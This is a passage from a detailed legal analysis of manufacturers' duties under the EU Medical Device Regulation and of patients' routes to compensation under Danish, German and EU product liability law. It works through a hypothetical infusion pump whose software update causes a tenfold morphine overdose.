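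- **Evaluation (Article 94).** An authority that has reason to believe a device may present an unacceptable risk, or otherwise breaks the rules, must evaluate it.
- **Unacceptable risk (Articles 95 and 96).** If the evaluation confirms the risk, the authority requires the manufacturer and other companies in the supply chain to correct, restrict, withdraw or recall the device. If they do not, the authority imposes measures itself and notifies the Commission and the other member states. The measures count as justified if nobody objects within two months, and the Commission examines any objection.
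- **Other breaches (Article 97).** If a device breaks the rules without presenting an unacceptable risk, the authority sets a reasonable period for putting the matter right. It can restrict or recall the device if the breach continues.

The inspectors can therefore visit the supplier that wrote the decimal routine and the hospital whose technicians installed it, so the authority need not rely on the manufacturer's account of what they did. The authority may end up with the only complete set of evidence about the accident. Being open to inspection does not make the supplier or the hospital responsible for the pump's compliance.

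### The patient's access to documents

The third part of Article 10(14) gives the patient a way to see some of that evidence. An authority that thinks a device has done harm, or has grounds for thinking so, must on request "facilitate" access to the manufacturer's information and documents. This help is for the patient or user who may have been injured, their legal successors, their health insurer and anyone else whom the damage affects. Recital 31 mentions this help in the same passage as the right to compensation, so the European Union evidently saw the two as connected.

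In the pump case, the patient could write to the authority in April. By then it would have the manufacturer's report and the measured rate of 25 against a set rate of 2.5, so it could hardly deny having reason to believe that the pump had injured her. She could ask for the risk file, the record of software tests and the parts of the technical file that explain how the manufacturer checked its supplier's work. She would not need to sue first, so she could use the documents to decide whether to sue, and whom.

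However, the provision has several limits:

- The authority has to accept that the device may have caused the damage. That is easy with a measured overdose but much harder when a diagnostic program has missed a tumour and nobody can say why.
- The documents are those necessary to demonstrate compliance. This covers the technical file but not clearly the source code, internal emails or individual complaints from other hospitals.
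- Data protection rules still apply, so the authority must protect information about other patients.
- Intellectual property rights still apply as well, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A manufacturer could use this to resist handing over detailed descriptions of its algorithms.
- The authority need not help at all where disclosure is ordinarily a matter for legal proceedings.

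The last exception, in the fourth subparagraph of Article 10(14), could remove most of the benefit to patients. In a country where courts routinely order companies to disclose documents, the authority can decline a patient's request and leave her to seek the documents in court, where she has to bring a claim before she has seen the evidence. The 2024 Directive provides for court-ordered disclosure throughout the EU, so authorities may rely on the exception more often for newer products. Article 10(14) also sets no deadline for the authority's answer, and it is unclear whether "facilitate" means that the authority must hand over its own copies or only that it must ask the manufacturer for the documents.

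Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja also write that the MDR gives the patient "special rights", and this access to documents is probably the clearest example. It supports their wider argument in practice, because a patient has to find out about a breach before relying on it in a national court.

### Whether a report is an admission

A manufacturer does not admit liability by reporting an incident. Article 87 requires a report even when a causal link is only reasonably possible, and even when the manufacturer doubts that the incident is reportable. A manufacturer can therefore be required to report an incident that later turns out to have had nothing to do with its device. The standard European incident report form also contains a disclaimer that submitting it does not amount to a conclusion that the device failed or caused the injury.

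The content of a report may still count against the manufacturer in a damages case. In its first report on the pump, the manufacturer would give the date it became aware of the problem. In its final report, it would identify the decimal routine as the cause, and in the field safety notice it would tell every hospital that the pump can deliver ten times the displayed rate. The MDR does not make any of these statements inadmissible, so national rules of evidence determine how a court can use them. The manufacturer can reasonably argue that its report of 11 March was a precaution, but it will struggle to argue this about a final report that explains exactly how its software went wrong.

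This gives manufacturers some reason to word their reports cautiously or to favour explanations such as user error. The deadlines and the authority's right to investigate discourage this. A late or misleading report is also a breach in itself, and would probably look worse in court than a frank one.

### What incident data can show about software

Most of the reports that would show how often software injures patients in Europe are not public. Under the MDR, manufacturers will send their incident reports and field safety notices to a European database, Eudamed. Authorities and the Commission have full access to the reports, while healthcare professionals and the public get "appropriate levels of access". The field safety notices must be public.

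The Commission made four of Eudamed's six modules compulsory from 28 May 2026, but not the module for incident reports. Until that module becomes compulsory, manufacturers report incidents through national systems, and outsiders have to collect safety notices from the websites of national authorities such as Germany's BfArM. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja cited a study of fourteen years of data from the US Food and Drug Administration as evidence of the risks that surgical robots pose.

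Researchers can count European safety notices, but the count does not measure how often software fails. Manufacturers issue a notice only when they take corrective action, so the count leaves out incidents that lead to no action. A single notice may concern one hospital or 40,000 pumps. The public notices also omit the sales figures in the periodic safety update reports, so researchers cannot calculate a failure rate from them.

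Software also makes it difficult to classify causes. A manufacturer may correct a worn motor by releasing software that runs it more slowly, and a search for "software update" would then count a mechanical fault as a software fault. A software fault may also be missed if a hospital attributes an overdose to the nurse and never reports it. In the pump case, the manufacturer's service desk at first suspected a sensor. Without the second accident, the complaint of 4 March might have stayed in the records as a hardware problem.

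These gaps complicate the argument that the manufacturer should be responsible because it has the best information. Regulators and patients then depend heavily on the manufacturer for data, even though it has the most to lose if the data are unfavourable.

### The proposed reform

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would relax several of these duties. The Commission had evaluated the device rules and found that they had made devices safer but at a high and often disproportionate cost, some of it from redundant reporting. It estimates that the package as a whole would save more than €3 billion a year. The main changes to monitoring and reporting are:

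| Duty | Now | Under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a serious incident without a shorter deadline | 15 days | 30 days |
| Updating the periodic safety report, class IIb and III | At least every year | In the first year after certification, then every two years or after a significant change in benefit or risk |
| Updating the periodic safety report, class IIa | When necessary and at least every two years | When necessary |
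| Telling authorities about corrective action identified through monitoring | Always | If the authority asks |

The two-day and ten-day deadlines would stay. The European Commission describes the 30-day period in its summary as covering serious incidents unrelated to death, serious deterioration of health or public health threats. The amendments do not quite match this description because they keep the word "unanticipated" in the ten-day rule. A manufacturer that had anticipated a serious injury in its risk file could argue for 30 days instead of 15.

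In the pump case, the deadline for reporting the saline complaint would move from 19 March to 3 April, which falls after the release of the corrected software. Manufacturers would still have to report immediately once a causal link is reasonably possible, so the longer period would mainly help those that are slow to investigate. An authority would most want early reports of near misses from these same manufacturers.

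The change to Article 83(4) would weaken Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja's broad reading of the duty to relay non-compliance. Manufacturers would still report serious incidents and field safety corrective actions, but an authority would learn of smaller corrections only if it asked, and it may not know to ask.

The proposal would expand some duties. A new Article 87a would require manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to the EU's cybersecurity agency and the national response teams within 30 days, even if no patient was at risk. The proposal would also remove one of the conditions for trend reports, that the risks have become or may become unacceptable when weighed against the benefits. Member states would have to give their authorities adequate staff, money and equipment, which partly addresses the two authors' concern about regulators without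 security expertise.

The proposal would also delete several provisions of Article 10 that matter to patients. Deleting paragraph 13 would have little effect, because Article 87 would still require the reports. The proposal would also remove paragraph 16, on compensation and financial cover, and the third and fourth parts of paragraph 14, which give patients access to documents through the authority. The European Commission explains in general terms that it wants to remove provisions that merely repeat requirements found elsewhere. This explanation fits paragraph 13 well, but it fits the access to documents less well, because a court order does not replace help that a patient can get before she sues. Neither the recitals nor the summary of the changes mentions that this access would be removed.

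The proposal would delete the list of duties that manufacturers outside the EU may not delegate to their authorised representative, which would remove some of the textual support for sole responsibility. It would also delete the rule that makes the representative jointly liable with these manufacturers, so one fewer party would share their liability under the MDR.

Consumer groups want stricter rules than the Commission proposed. BEUC's *Consumer Recommendations Revision of the EU Medical Devices Regulations* (2026) calls for more frequent safety update reports and an easy way for consumers to report incidents. It also says manufacturers must be able to compensate patients for damage from defective devices.

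The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. According to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, the committee's version largely retains the Commission's proposal, with some changes. Most of the deletions in Article 10 have therefore probably survived so far. The TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, said that the committee had missed a chance to improve patient safety and warned that fewer independent checks could create new risks. Some of its members have a commercial interest in the outcome because they work as notified bodies and are paid for such checks. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text, and until they do, the 15-day deadline and the patient's access to documents remain in force.

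## Does breaking the device rules make the manufacturer liable?

By the end of March, the pump's manufacturer has probably broken several of these rules. The pump failed the accuracy requirement in Annex I, the manufacturer's tests missed a tenfold error, and its service desk logged the first complaint as a possible sensor fault. A competent authority can act on any of these breaches. But the patient needs a legal basis for claiming compensation for a breach of the MDR.

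Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja treat the breach itself as most of the reason to hold the manufacturer liable. They argue that Article 10 is a legal rule, that breaking a legal rule is good evidence of carelessness, and that a careless company must pay for the injuries it causes. On the opposing view, the manufacturer owes these duties to the authorities, which have their own sanctions, and compensation depends entirely on other law. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja concede part of this view when they write that, as a general rule, a manufacturer answers only to the regulator in its place of business. They add that a patient in any member state can still sue it under the EU's rules on jurisdiction. The court would still need a legal rule that makes the manufacturer pay.

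### Compensation and financial cover in Article 10(16)

Article 10(16) is the only paragraph of Article 10 that deals with compensation in general. If a defective device has harmed people or companies, they can claim compensation to the extent that EU and national law allow it. The paragraph also requires manufacturers to have sufficient financial cover for their potential liability under the 1985 Directive, in proportion to the risk class, the type of device and the size of the company. National law may give patients more protection.

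Specialists have read the first sentence in opposite ways. A 2019 German-language article from the reinsurer Gen Re treated it as an independent basis for a claim, so that a patient could rely on it directly. Another Gen Re article argued that neither the old device law nor the MDR provides a basis for a damages claim. On that reading, a German patient has to claim under Germany's Product Liability Act and Civil Code.

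The wording favours the second reading. A rule that creates a claim normally settles who is liable, whether fault matters, which losses count and how long the claimant has to sue. Article 10(16) leaves all of this to other law. It also concerns a "defective" device, a term from product liability, and does not mention a device that breaches the MDR. The financial cover it requires likewise relates to strict liability under the 1985 Directive. The paragraph does not connect a breach of the manufacturer's other duties with damages.

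However, "national law" in Article 10(16) includes fault-based liability, so the paragraph does not stop a national court from treating a breach of the device rules as negligence. If the legislators delete it, as the Commission has proposed, patients will lose the guarantee of financial cover but will probably still be able to claim compensation.

### Danish law: a breach as evidence of carelessness

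Danish fault-based liability comes mostly from case law. The claimant must satisfy four conditions, and she loses if she fails on any one of them:

- **Carelessness.** The manufacturer acted less carefully than it should have. Danish lawyers call this *culpa*.
- **Loss.** She has suffered damage that a court can express in money, such as the cost of care and lost earnings.
- **Causal link.** The carelessness, more likely than not, caused the injury.
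- **Adequacy.** The injury is a reasonably foreseeable result of the carelessness and not a freak consequence of it.

Danish courts traditionally tested for carelessness by asking what a sensible and careful person would have done. According to Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja, who rely on a standard Danish textbook, the test is moving towards whether the defendant broke a rule, legal or otherwise, or departed from normal practice. The more closely the rule relates to the accident, the more the breach helps the claimant. In their example, a manufacturer that had broken data protection law would find it harder to defend a lawsuit over a hacked robot, even though the lawsuit did not concern personal data.

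For the pump, the Annex I rule that a device must deliver a set dose accurately relates very directly to the accident. The duty to control suppliers relates to it less directly, and the duty to keep the declaration of conformity up to date is so remote that a judge might give it no weight.

The two authors are inconsistent about how much Article 10 proves. In their analysis of the MDR, they describe the article as a "clear way to show liability in national law", because the manufacturer breaks a legal rule whenever it could have prevented or mitigated its robot's failure. They refer to their chapter on Danish law for details, but there they write that the manufacturer has no special law to break, although such a breach would normally be enough to show carelessness. The patient therefore has to argue more generally that the manufacturer failed to prevent the attack.

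They probably use "special law" to mean legislation on robots or cyberattacks, which Denmark lacked apart from its rules on network security. The MDR covers attacks only through interpretation and non-binding guidance, so a judge might hesitate to treat it as a rule about hacking. They conclude more modestly that a breach of the manufacturer's duties can effectively "support" an argument of carelessness. The pump's patient is in a better position because no attacker is involved and Annex I expressly addresses devices that deliver the wrong amount.

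A larger difficulty is that some of the manufacturer's duties concern results and others concern conduct. Article 10(1) requires a compliant device, and a manufacturer can breach it despite taking every reasonable precaution, so a breach shows that something was wrong with the pump but not that anyone was careless. The duties to run a risk management system, control suppliers and validate software concern what the company did, so breaching one of them comes much closer to carelessness. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja avoid the problem by counting only failures that the manufacturer "could have" prevented or mitigated, but the patient then has to prove that the manufacturer could have done so.

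Danish judges are stricter with professionals. In U.2010.1350H, a Supreme Court case, a company installed ventilation equipment at a customer's address, and a fire broke out after its workers had left. The cause was a known defect involving smoke cartridges, which the company was aware of, partly from its own experience. The court held that the company had acted carelessly because it was a professional in the business and knew of the defect. The court went further in an older case, U.1957.109H, where the back of a seat on an amusement park ride gave way and a 14-year-old girl fell out. She had not put any unusual strain on the seat, so the park had to pay unless it could show that the seat was strong enough, which it could not.

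The ventilation case would help the patient only on the question of what the manufacturer knew. Before 4 March, the manufacturer had no experience of the decimal fault. After the clinic's complaint about the saline bag, it had one report, which is less experience than the installer had in the ventilation case. The amusement park case may be more useful, because the nurse used the pump normally and it failed to perform its only function.

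A claimant who proves carelessness must also prove that it caused the harm. In U.2011.354Ø, decided by the Eastern High Court, Somali pirates captured a ship and crew members sued their employer. The captain had not ordered extra lookouts in dangerous waters or taught the crew to use the alarms. The court agreed that this was careless but rejected the claim because the pirates would have taken the ship anyway.

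The pump's manufacturer could hardly use the same defence for its testing. If someone had loaded the update onto a pump, entered 2.5 and measured the flow, the fault would have shown within minutes, and the company would presumably not have released that version. Adequacy should not be difficult to prove either. An overdose is the most foreseeable result of a dosing error, and Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja expect bodily injury, professional status and the manufacturer's special role under the MDR to help the claimant meet this condition.

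### German law: which rules protect the patient

In Denmark, a judge can consider any broken rule as evidence and decide how much weight to give it. In Germany, a breach can also be a separate ground of liability, but only if the broken rule is what lawyers call a protective rule. Both routes are in § 823 of the Civil Code. Under § 823(1), anyone who intentionally or negligently injures another person's body, health or property must pay for the damage. Under § 823(2), the same applies to anyone who breaks a protective rule, which is a law "intended to protect another person".

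German courts have derived detailed duties for manufacturers from § 823(1), known together as producer liability. A manufacturer must design and make its products carefully, give proper instructions, and monitor the products after sale. If it learns of a danger, it must warn users and, where necessary, take further steps such as a recall. The duty to monitor and respond overlaps heavily with post-market surveillance under Article 83 of the MDR but does not depend on the MDR. The patient can argue that a careful manufacturer would have investigated the saline complaint at once, and use Article 83 as evidence of what careful manufacturers do.

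Practitioners treat the breach of a protective rule as a separate liability risk for companies. In *Künstliche Intelligenz trifft Medical Device Regulation*, a presentation on artificial intelligence for Germany's medical technology association, Van Hövell (2026) listed it alongside product liability and producer liability.

§ 823(2) matters less to the pump's patient than to people who have lost only money, because § 823(1) already covers a negligent injury to her body but does not generally protect against purely financial loss. The main advantage of § 823(2) for her is that a breach of a protective rule can make liability easier to establish. If the hospital has to rent replacement pumps for three weeks, it would need a contract claim or a protective rule to recover the cost.

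Germany's highest civil court sets out the test for a protective rule in the Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil vom 27. Februar 2020* (2020):

1. The rule must aim, at least partly, to protect individuals or a particular group. It may mainly serve the public, but a benefit that individuals receive only as a side effect is not enough.
2. An individual claim for damages must make sense and fit into the liability system as a whole.
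3. The injury must be an instance of the danger that the rule was meant to prevent.
4. The injured person must belong to the group that the rule was meant to protect.

The defendant must also have been at fault, even if the rule can be broken without fault. A German court therefore could not award damages under § 823(2) merely because the pump did not meet the requirements of Annex I.

### Schmitt and the breast implant cases

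The courts worked out how this test applies to medical devices in lawsuits over French breast implants. The manufacturer, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), had filled them with industrial silicone instead of the approved material. Before each announced inspection, it switched production back to the approved process and hid the evidence. The French authority discovered the fraud in 2010, and PIP became insolvent.

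Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. Because the manufacturer could not pay, she sued TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that had assessed its quality system, for €40,000. TÜV Rheinland had visited the factory eight times in ten years, always with notice, and had never examined the business records. Schmitt argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong silicone. Whether the rules on notified bodies were protective depended on the purpose of the EU directive behind them, so the Bundesgerichtshof asked the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) about that purpose.

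In *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) (Schmitt), the CJEU held that the device directive aimed to protect the people on whom devices are used, and that the notified body's involvement served the same purpose. A notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. However, it had to be alert, and once there was evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations.

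The Court nevertheless refused to derive a right to damages from this protective purpose. It gave three reasons:

- A directive can impose supervisory duties, and can aim to protect injured people, without giving those people rights when the supervisor fails.
- The device directive did not mention the civil liability of notified bodies, so it could not be said to regulate the conditions for compensation.
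- The directive required notified bodies to have liability insurance, but this alone did not oblige member states to give patients a claim against them.

National law therefore determined whether TÜV Rheinland had to pay, subject to two limits. Under the principle of equivalence, a state may not treat claims that rest on EU law less favourably than similar domestic ones. Under the principle of effectiveness, a state may not make claims that rest on EU law practically impossible or excessively difficult. The Court also confirmed that the 1985 Directive allows claims on other grounds, such as fault.

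Schmitt lost in Germany because the courts found no breach of duty. The Bundesgerichtshof left open whether the rules were protective, but answered that question in 2020 in a case brought by a health insurer. The insurer wanted TÜV Rheinland to reimburse €50,287.15 for further operations on 26 women. The lower courts had dismissed the claim as legally impossible. The Bundesgerichtshof reversed them and held that the German rules on assessing class III devices were protective, because their main purpose was to protect the health of individual patients. It sent the case back for findings on whether TÜV Rheinland had broken its duties and caused the loss.

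Nearly all of this reasoning about the purpose of the rules also applies to a manufacturer under Article 10. In Schmitt, the Court described the manufacturer as the party responsible "in the first place" for a device's compliance. The German provision at the centre of the 2020 case was addressed to manufacturers, and the Bundesgerichtshof had to explain why it covered notified bodies as well. It would be odd if a patient could rely on the rules against the company that checked the device but not against the company that made it.

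The CJEU's first reason against a right to damages is also weaker here, because it concerned bodies that supervise others, and a manufacturer is not a supervisor. That reason is still an obstacle to suing the state when a regulator fails to enforce the MDR, which Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja suggest a patient might be able to do in some countries. After Schmitt, the patient would probably have to base that claim on national law.

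The second and third reasons apply to manufacturers with more force. Article 10(16) of the MDR mentions compensation but refers to other law instead of setting conditions, which leads to the same result. If the duty to have insurance did not create a claim, the duty to have financial cover does not either. The duty to have cover may still protect patients in practice. Neumann's *Der Fall „TÜV Rheinland, Allianz* summarises a later PIP case in which the company's insurance covered damage only in France. In 2020 the CJEU held that this was not unlawful discrimination against patients elsewhere. Today, a manufacturer that sold a device across the EU with such a policy would have trouble calling its cover "sufficient".

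There are other reasons to be cautious about the German ruling. It concerned class III devices, whereas the pump is in class IIb, and it concerned assessment before sale, whereas much of Article 10 deals with what happens after sale. An implementing act has also replaced the statute that the court interpreted, as a Bundestag bill provided. The court had pointed to the old statute's declared purpose of protecting patients, users and others. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja note that Article 1 of the MDR does not mention patient safety, which a manufacturer could use to argue that the MDR's rules are not protective. But recital 2 refers to a high level of health protection for patients and users, and the CJEU relied on recitals of this kind in Schmitt.

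A German court would therefore probably treat the requirements for safe design as protective. It might not treat all of Article 10 that way, since the test applies to individual rules, not whole regulations. It could also decide that a further claim is unnecessary because manufacturers are already strictly liable for defects. The Bundesgerichtshof did not seem troubled by that overlap, and observed that manufacturers can be liable under both the Product Liability Act and § 823.

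### Mercedes-Benz and the right of individual buyers

Six years after Schmitt, the CJEU did derive a right to damages from product rules, in a case about cars. An individual known as QB sued Mercedes-Benz over diesel software that reduced exhaust cleaning in cold weather. EU law prohibits such "defeat devices", with narrow exceptions. The Bundesgerichtshof had held that the rules on vehicle approval served road safety, health and the environment, and did not protect a buyer's financial interests. Several regional courts disagreed, and one of them referred QB's case to the CJEU.

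In Mercedes-Benz (full text on BAILII), the Court reasoned that the ban on defeat devices, taken alone, pursues a general environmental aim. But the ban is part of a wider system of vehicle approval, which requires the manufacturer to give the individual buyer a certificate of conformity. The buyer needs this certificate to register the car. It creates "a direct link" between manufacturer and buyer, and guarantees to the buyer that the car complies with EU law. The Court concluded that the rules protect the buyer's specific interests as well as public ones, and that member states must provide a right to compensation if a prohibited device has caused the buyer damage.

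National law still determines details such as whether to deduct the benefit the buyer got from driving the car, as long as the compensation is adequate. Carrasco Perera (2023), in *The manufacturer must compensate the purchaser for damage*, called the ruling the most controversial of the diesel rulings in private law. German courts then changed course and now presume the manufacturer was at fault, awarding buyers between 5% and 15% of the purchase price.

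A follow-up case, the CJEU's *CM and DS v Volkswagen AG* (2025), is closer to the pump. One buyer, DS, had a Volkswagen with an illegal device that recognised emissions tests. The German authority ordered Volkswagen to remove it, and in 2017 the company did so with a software update that the authority had approved. The update installed another defeat device, the cold-weather kind. The Court held that the buyer's right to compensation also covers a device installed by an update after the vehicle's approval. It also held that the manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that the authority had approved the device, or would have done so if asked.

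The patient's lawyer could use these rulings to argue that Article 10 gives her a right under EU law, whatever Danish or German law provides:

- The duties in both cases fall on the manufacturer itself, unlike in Schmitt.
- The pump's manufacturer also declares that its product complies with EU law, and must keep that declaration up to date.
- Article 113 of the MDR requires effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties, and the Court relied on a similar provision for cars.
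- Her health surely deserves at least as much protection as the resale value of a car.

The manufacturer would reply that the "direct link" is missing. A car buyer receives a certificate with the car and cannot register it without one. The hospital, not the patient, bought the pump, and the patient will never see its declaration of conformity, which is in the manufacturer's files. The CE mark on the casing is a poor substitute for a certificate, since the Bundesgerichtshof denied in its 2020 ruling that the mark was a special seal of quality that patients could trust more.

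Car owners and injured patients also differ in what they can claim under product liability law, a difference neither ruling discusses. That law does not compensate buyers for the reduced value of the defective product itself, so without a new right many car owners would have had no claim against the manufacturer under EU rules. A patient injured by a defective device can already claim against the manufacturer for that harm. A court therefore has less reason to derive a second right from the MDR to make EU law effective.

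These objections are strong enough that a patient should not rely on Mercedes-Benz alone. The most likely position at present is that Article 10 is partly meant to protect her, as Schmitt suggests, but that national law determines what a breach entitles her to. The two limits in Schmitt could still help her. If Danish judges treat the breach of a Danish safety rule as evidence of carelessness, the principle of equivalence is a good argument for giving a breach of the MDR the same weight. After the Volkswagen case, the manufacturer would also find it harder to argue that the notified body's certificate excused it.

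### Breaches that injure and breaches that do not

Even a court that accepts all of this will ask whether the particular breach caused the injury. The manufacturer's duties differ greatly in this respect:

| Duty under the MDR | How a breach could injure someone | Value to the pump's patient |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design and testing (Article 10(1), Annex I) | The device itself does the harm | High |
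| Control of suppliers (Article 10(9)) | A faulty part gets into the device | High, if a proper check would have caught it |
| Monitoring (Article 83) | The manufacturer overlooks a warning sign | Depends on the complaint of 4 March |
| Correction or recall (Article 10(12)) | A device with a known fault stays in use | Depends on what the manufacturer knew before 10 March |
| Incident reporting (Article 87) | Authorities and other hospitals learn too late | Low for her, higher for later patients |
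| Declaration and records (Articles 10 and 19) | Rarely at all | Mainly as evidence |
| Financial cover (Article 10(16)) | Not at all, though she may go unpaid | None for proving liability |

Late reporting is the clearest example of the problem. Suppose the manufacturer had reported the morphine accident of 10 March on 2 April, well after the last possible deadline. This would plainly have breached Article 87, and the authority could have imposed a penalty. But the patient already had brain damage when the duty to report arose, so reporting on time could not have helped her. A claim based on the late report would fail for the same reason as the claim against the shipowner in the pirate case. In Germany it would also fail the test for protective rules, because the duty to report an accident is meant to prevent future accidents.

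A later patient would have a better case, though still a difficult one. If the manufacturer had kept quiet and the same fault had injured a man in a third hospital on 25 March, he would have to connect his injury with the missing report. That would mean showing that the authority would have reacted quickly, that it would have made the manufacturer warn hospitals, that the warning would have reached the right people before 25 March, and that they would have stopped using the pump. If each step independently had an 80% chance, the chance of all four would be about 41%, which is less than even. At 90% each, it would be about 66%. His claim could therefore depend on how fast the authority usually works.

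He would do better to rely on the manufacturer's own failure to warn hospitals. The manufacturer had measured the overdose on a test pump by 11 March, so it had every reason to tell hospitals to stop using the pumps, whether or not it had reported anything to the authority. This argument removes two of the four steps. It also makes his claim similar to the Danish ventilation case, in which a professional knew of a danger and did too little about it, and brings the claim within the German duty to monitor products after sale.

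The first patient can make a similar argument about the saline complaint, because that incident happened before her injury. Her claim would rest on the service desk's failure to have the pump tested, not on the reporting deadline, which had not yet passed when she was injured.

Poor paperwork may still help the claimant as evidence. If the manufacturer has no record of testing the supplier's module in a complete pump, a judge may conclude that it never did. In that case, the lack of testing caused the injury, not the lack of a record. For newer products, the 2024 Directive goes further and presumes a defect if the manufacturer has broken certain safety requirements.

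A lapsed certificate is a harder case. Suppose the pump's certificate had expired a month before the manufacturer sold the pump to the hospital. The sale would have been unlawful, so if the manufacturer had obeyed the law, the pump would not have been at the patient's bedside. In a literal sense the breach caused her injury. But the decimal fault arrived years later in an update, and it would have been just as dangerous in a pump with a valid certificate. Danish courts can reject such a claim for lack of adequacy, and German courts can reject it because the injury is not the danger that the rule was meant to prevent. The patient could overcome this only by showing that the notified body, in a renewed assessment, would have found the weakness in the manufacturer's software testing.

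## The view that liability follows the defect, not the breach

Under strict product liability, the lapsed certificate would hardly matter. Article 1 of the 1985 Directive makes a manufacturer liable for damage caused by a defect in its product, and Article 4 requires the injured person to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Neither article mentions the manufacturer's conduct, so the patient on the pump would not need to know who wrote the decimal routine or when the manufacturer reported the accident.

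On this view, a manufacturer that performed every duty in Article 10 of the MDR is still liable for an unsafe pump, so sole responsibility adds little to a damages claim. Relying on the defect rather than the breach makes the most difference for the man whom the same fault injured on 25 March. He does not have to prove the four steps between the missing incident report and his bedside, as he would if he relied on the report.

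The EU's lawmakers called liability without fault the only adequate way to apportion the risks of modern technical production fairly, and repeated the point almost word for word when they replaced the directive in 2024. A manufacturer can spread the cost of a rare failure over every pump it sells, which a patient cannot do.

The patient can sue the pump's manufacturer even though she did not buy the pump. The Danish courts settled this long before the 1985 Directive, in U.1960.576H, where two hospital patients won compensation from the manufacturer of the oxygen machines that had injured them. Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja take the case to mean that a patient can sue the manufacturer of a defective device directly instead of the hospital.

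They also describe two Danish cases on proving, without direct evidence, that a product caused damage. In U.1939.16H, cattle died after eating the defendant's black treacle. No vet could establish the cause clinically, but the animals had been healthy, and those that had not eaten the treacle survived. The Supreme Court found no other plausible explanation and ruled for the farmer. In U.2003.1706H, a grower's roses stopped growing crookedly after he changed peat. An expert found nothing wrong with the original peat, and the grower lost because the improvement did not prove that the peat had caused the problem.

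The patient on the pump has better evidence than either claimant, because the manufacturer's engineers measured the overdose on a test pump. Without that measurement, she would have to rule out other explanations, such as a nurse typing 25 or a pharmacy mixing the syringe too strong.

### Pumps sold before 9 December 2026

The pump reached the market in 2023, so the 1985 Directive governs her claim. The 2024 Directive was originally to cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 Directive continued to cover those placed on the market before that date, so neither covered a pump first sold on 9 December itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this one-day gap in May by changing "after 9 December" to "after 8 December". The applicable law depends on when the individual pump was placed on the market, not when its model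 was. A ward could therefore have two identical pumps under different liability laws, if one was first supplied on 4 December 2026 and the other on 14 December.

Under Article 6 of the 1985 Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, considering all the circumstances, including the product's presentation, its reasonably expected use and the time when the manufacturer put it into circulation. A pump that delivers ten times the displayed dose is plainly defective. The manufacturer's best chance of avoiding liability is therefore one of the defences in Article 7, which it has to prove.

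Rosager Ludvigsen and Nagaraja focus on the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge when the product went into circulation. They call the burden of proof "incredibly high" because the knowledge of the whole industry counts, not just the manufacturer's. Danish courts also ask whether the damage was "systemic", meaning that it came from a known and unavoidable danger. In U.2015.572H, a smoker with cancer lost to a tobacco company on this ground. Neither argument would help the pump's manufacturer. The first would fail because a simple test would have revealed that the pump multiplied doses by ten, and the second because nobody knew of the danger.

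A different defence is a much greater threat to the patient's claim. The manufacturer escapes liability if the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. The pump read decimal points correctly in 2023, and the update of 2 March 2026 introduced the fault. On a literal reading, the manufacturer sold a safe pump and owes nothing under the 1985 Directive, even though it created the fault itself.

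The patient can reply that the pump was already defective in 2023 because it had no independent safeguard, such as a flow sensor, to catch a wrong dose. The update would then only have exposed that defect. This argument depends on what people could expect of an infusion pump in 2023, which is a matter for expert witnesses. She can also reply that the update is itself a product, which the manufacturer put into circulation in March 2026 with the defect already in it. This second argument works only if software counts as a product.

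### Was software a product under the old law?

The 1985 Directive defines a product as any movable, including electricity, but does not mention software. Code that comes inside a pump is part of the pump, so nobody needs to classify it separately. The dispute is about software that people download, use online or install later.

Supporters of including software argue that the directive was meant to deal with the risks of modern technology, and that liability should not depend on whether an update arrives on a memory stick or over a network. Opponents answer that "movables" ordinarily means physical things, and that the legislators had to mention electricity expressly because the word would not otherwise have covered it. The 2024 Directive can support either side. Its recitals refer to legal uncertainty created by new technology about the meaning of "product", but describe the inclusion of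 software as a clarification, which suggests that software was already covered.

The nearest ruling concerns health advice in a newspaper. On the last day of 2016, Austria's Kronen-Zeitung recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice, suffered a toxic skin reaction and sued the publisher. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) that a printed newspaper with inaccurate health advice is not a defective product, because the advice was not a property of the newspaper, which was only its medium. The barristers' chambers 2TG wrote in *Is advice in a newspaper a product?* (2021) that the health advice was a service and that the directive does not cover services.

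The Court did not rule on software, although Van Gool (2022), in *Case C-65/20 Krone*, thought the judgment brought some clarity for software. A software company could argue that its program, like the article, is only information on a medium. This argument is weak for the pump, because the decimal routine drives a motor that pushes morphine into a vein, whereas the horseradish article could injure nobody until a reader acted on it. The argument would be more plausible for an app that displays a recommended dose to a doctor, who then decides whether to follow it. But such an app still differs from a newspaper because it calculates the dose from the patient's data.

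The patient therefore has a reasonable argument that the update was a product, but the court could reject it. If the court also rejects her argument about the missing safeguard, she is left with the fault-based claims examined in the previous section. So for a device sold before the changeover, the manufacturer's breaches of the MDR may decide the case, particularly when a later update introduced the fault.

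### Boston Scientific and devices that share a fault

The most important ruling on medical devices under the 1985 Directive is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Boston Scientific Medizintechnik GmbH gegen AOK Sachsen-Anhalt* (2015). It concerned heart implants imported into Germany by a company that later merged with Boston Scientific.

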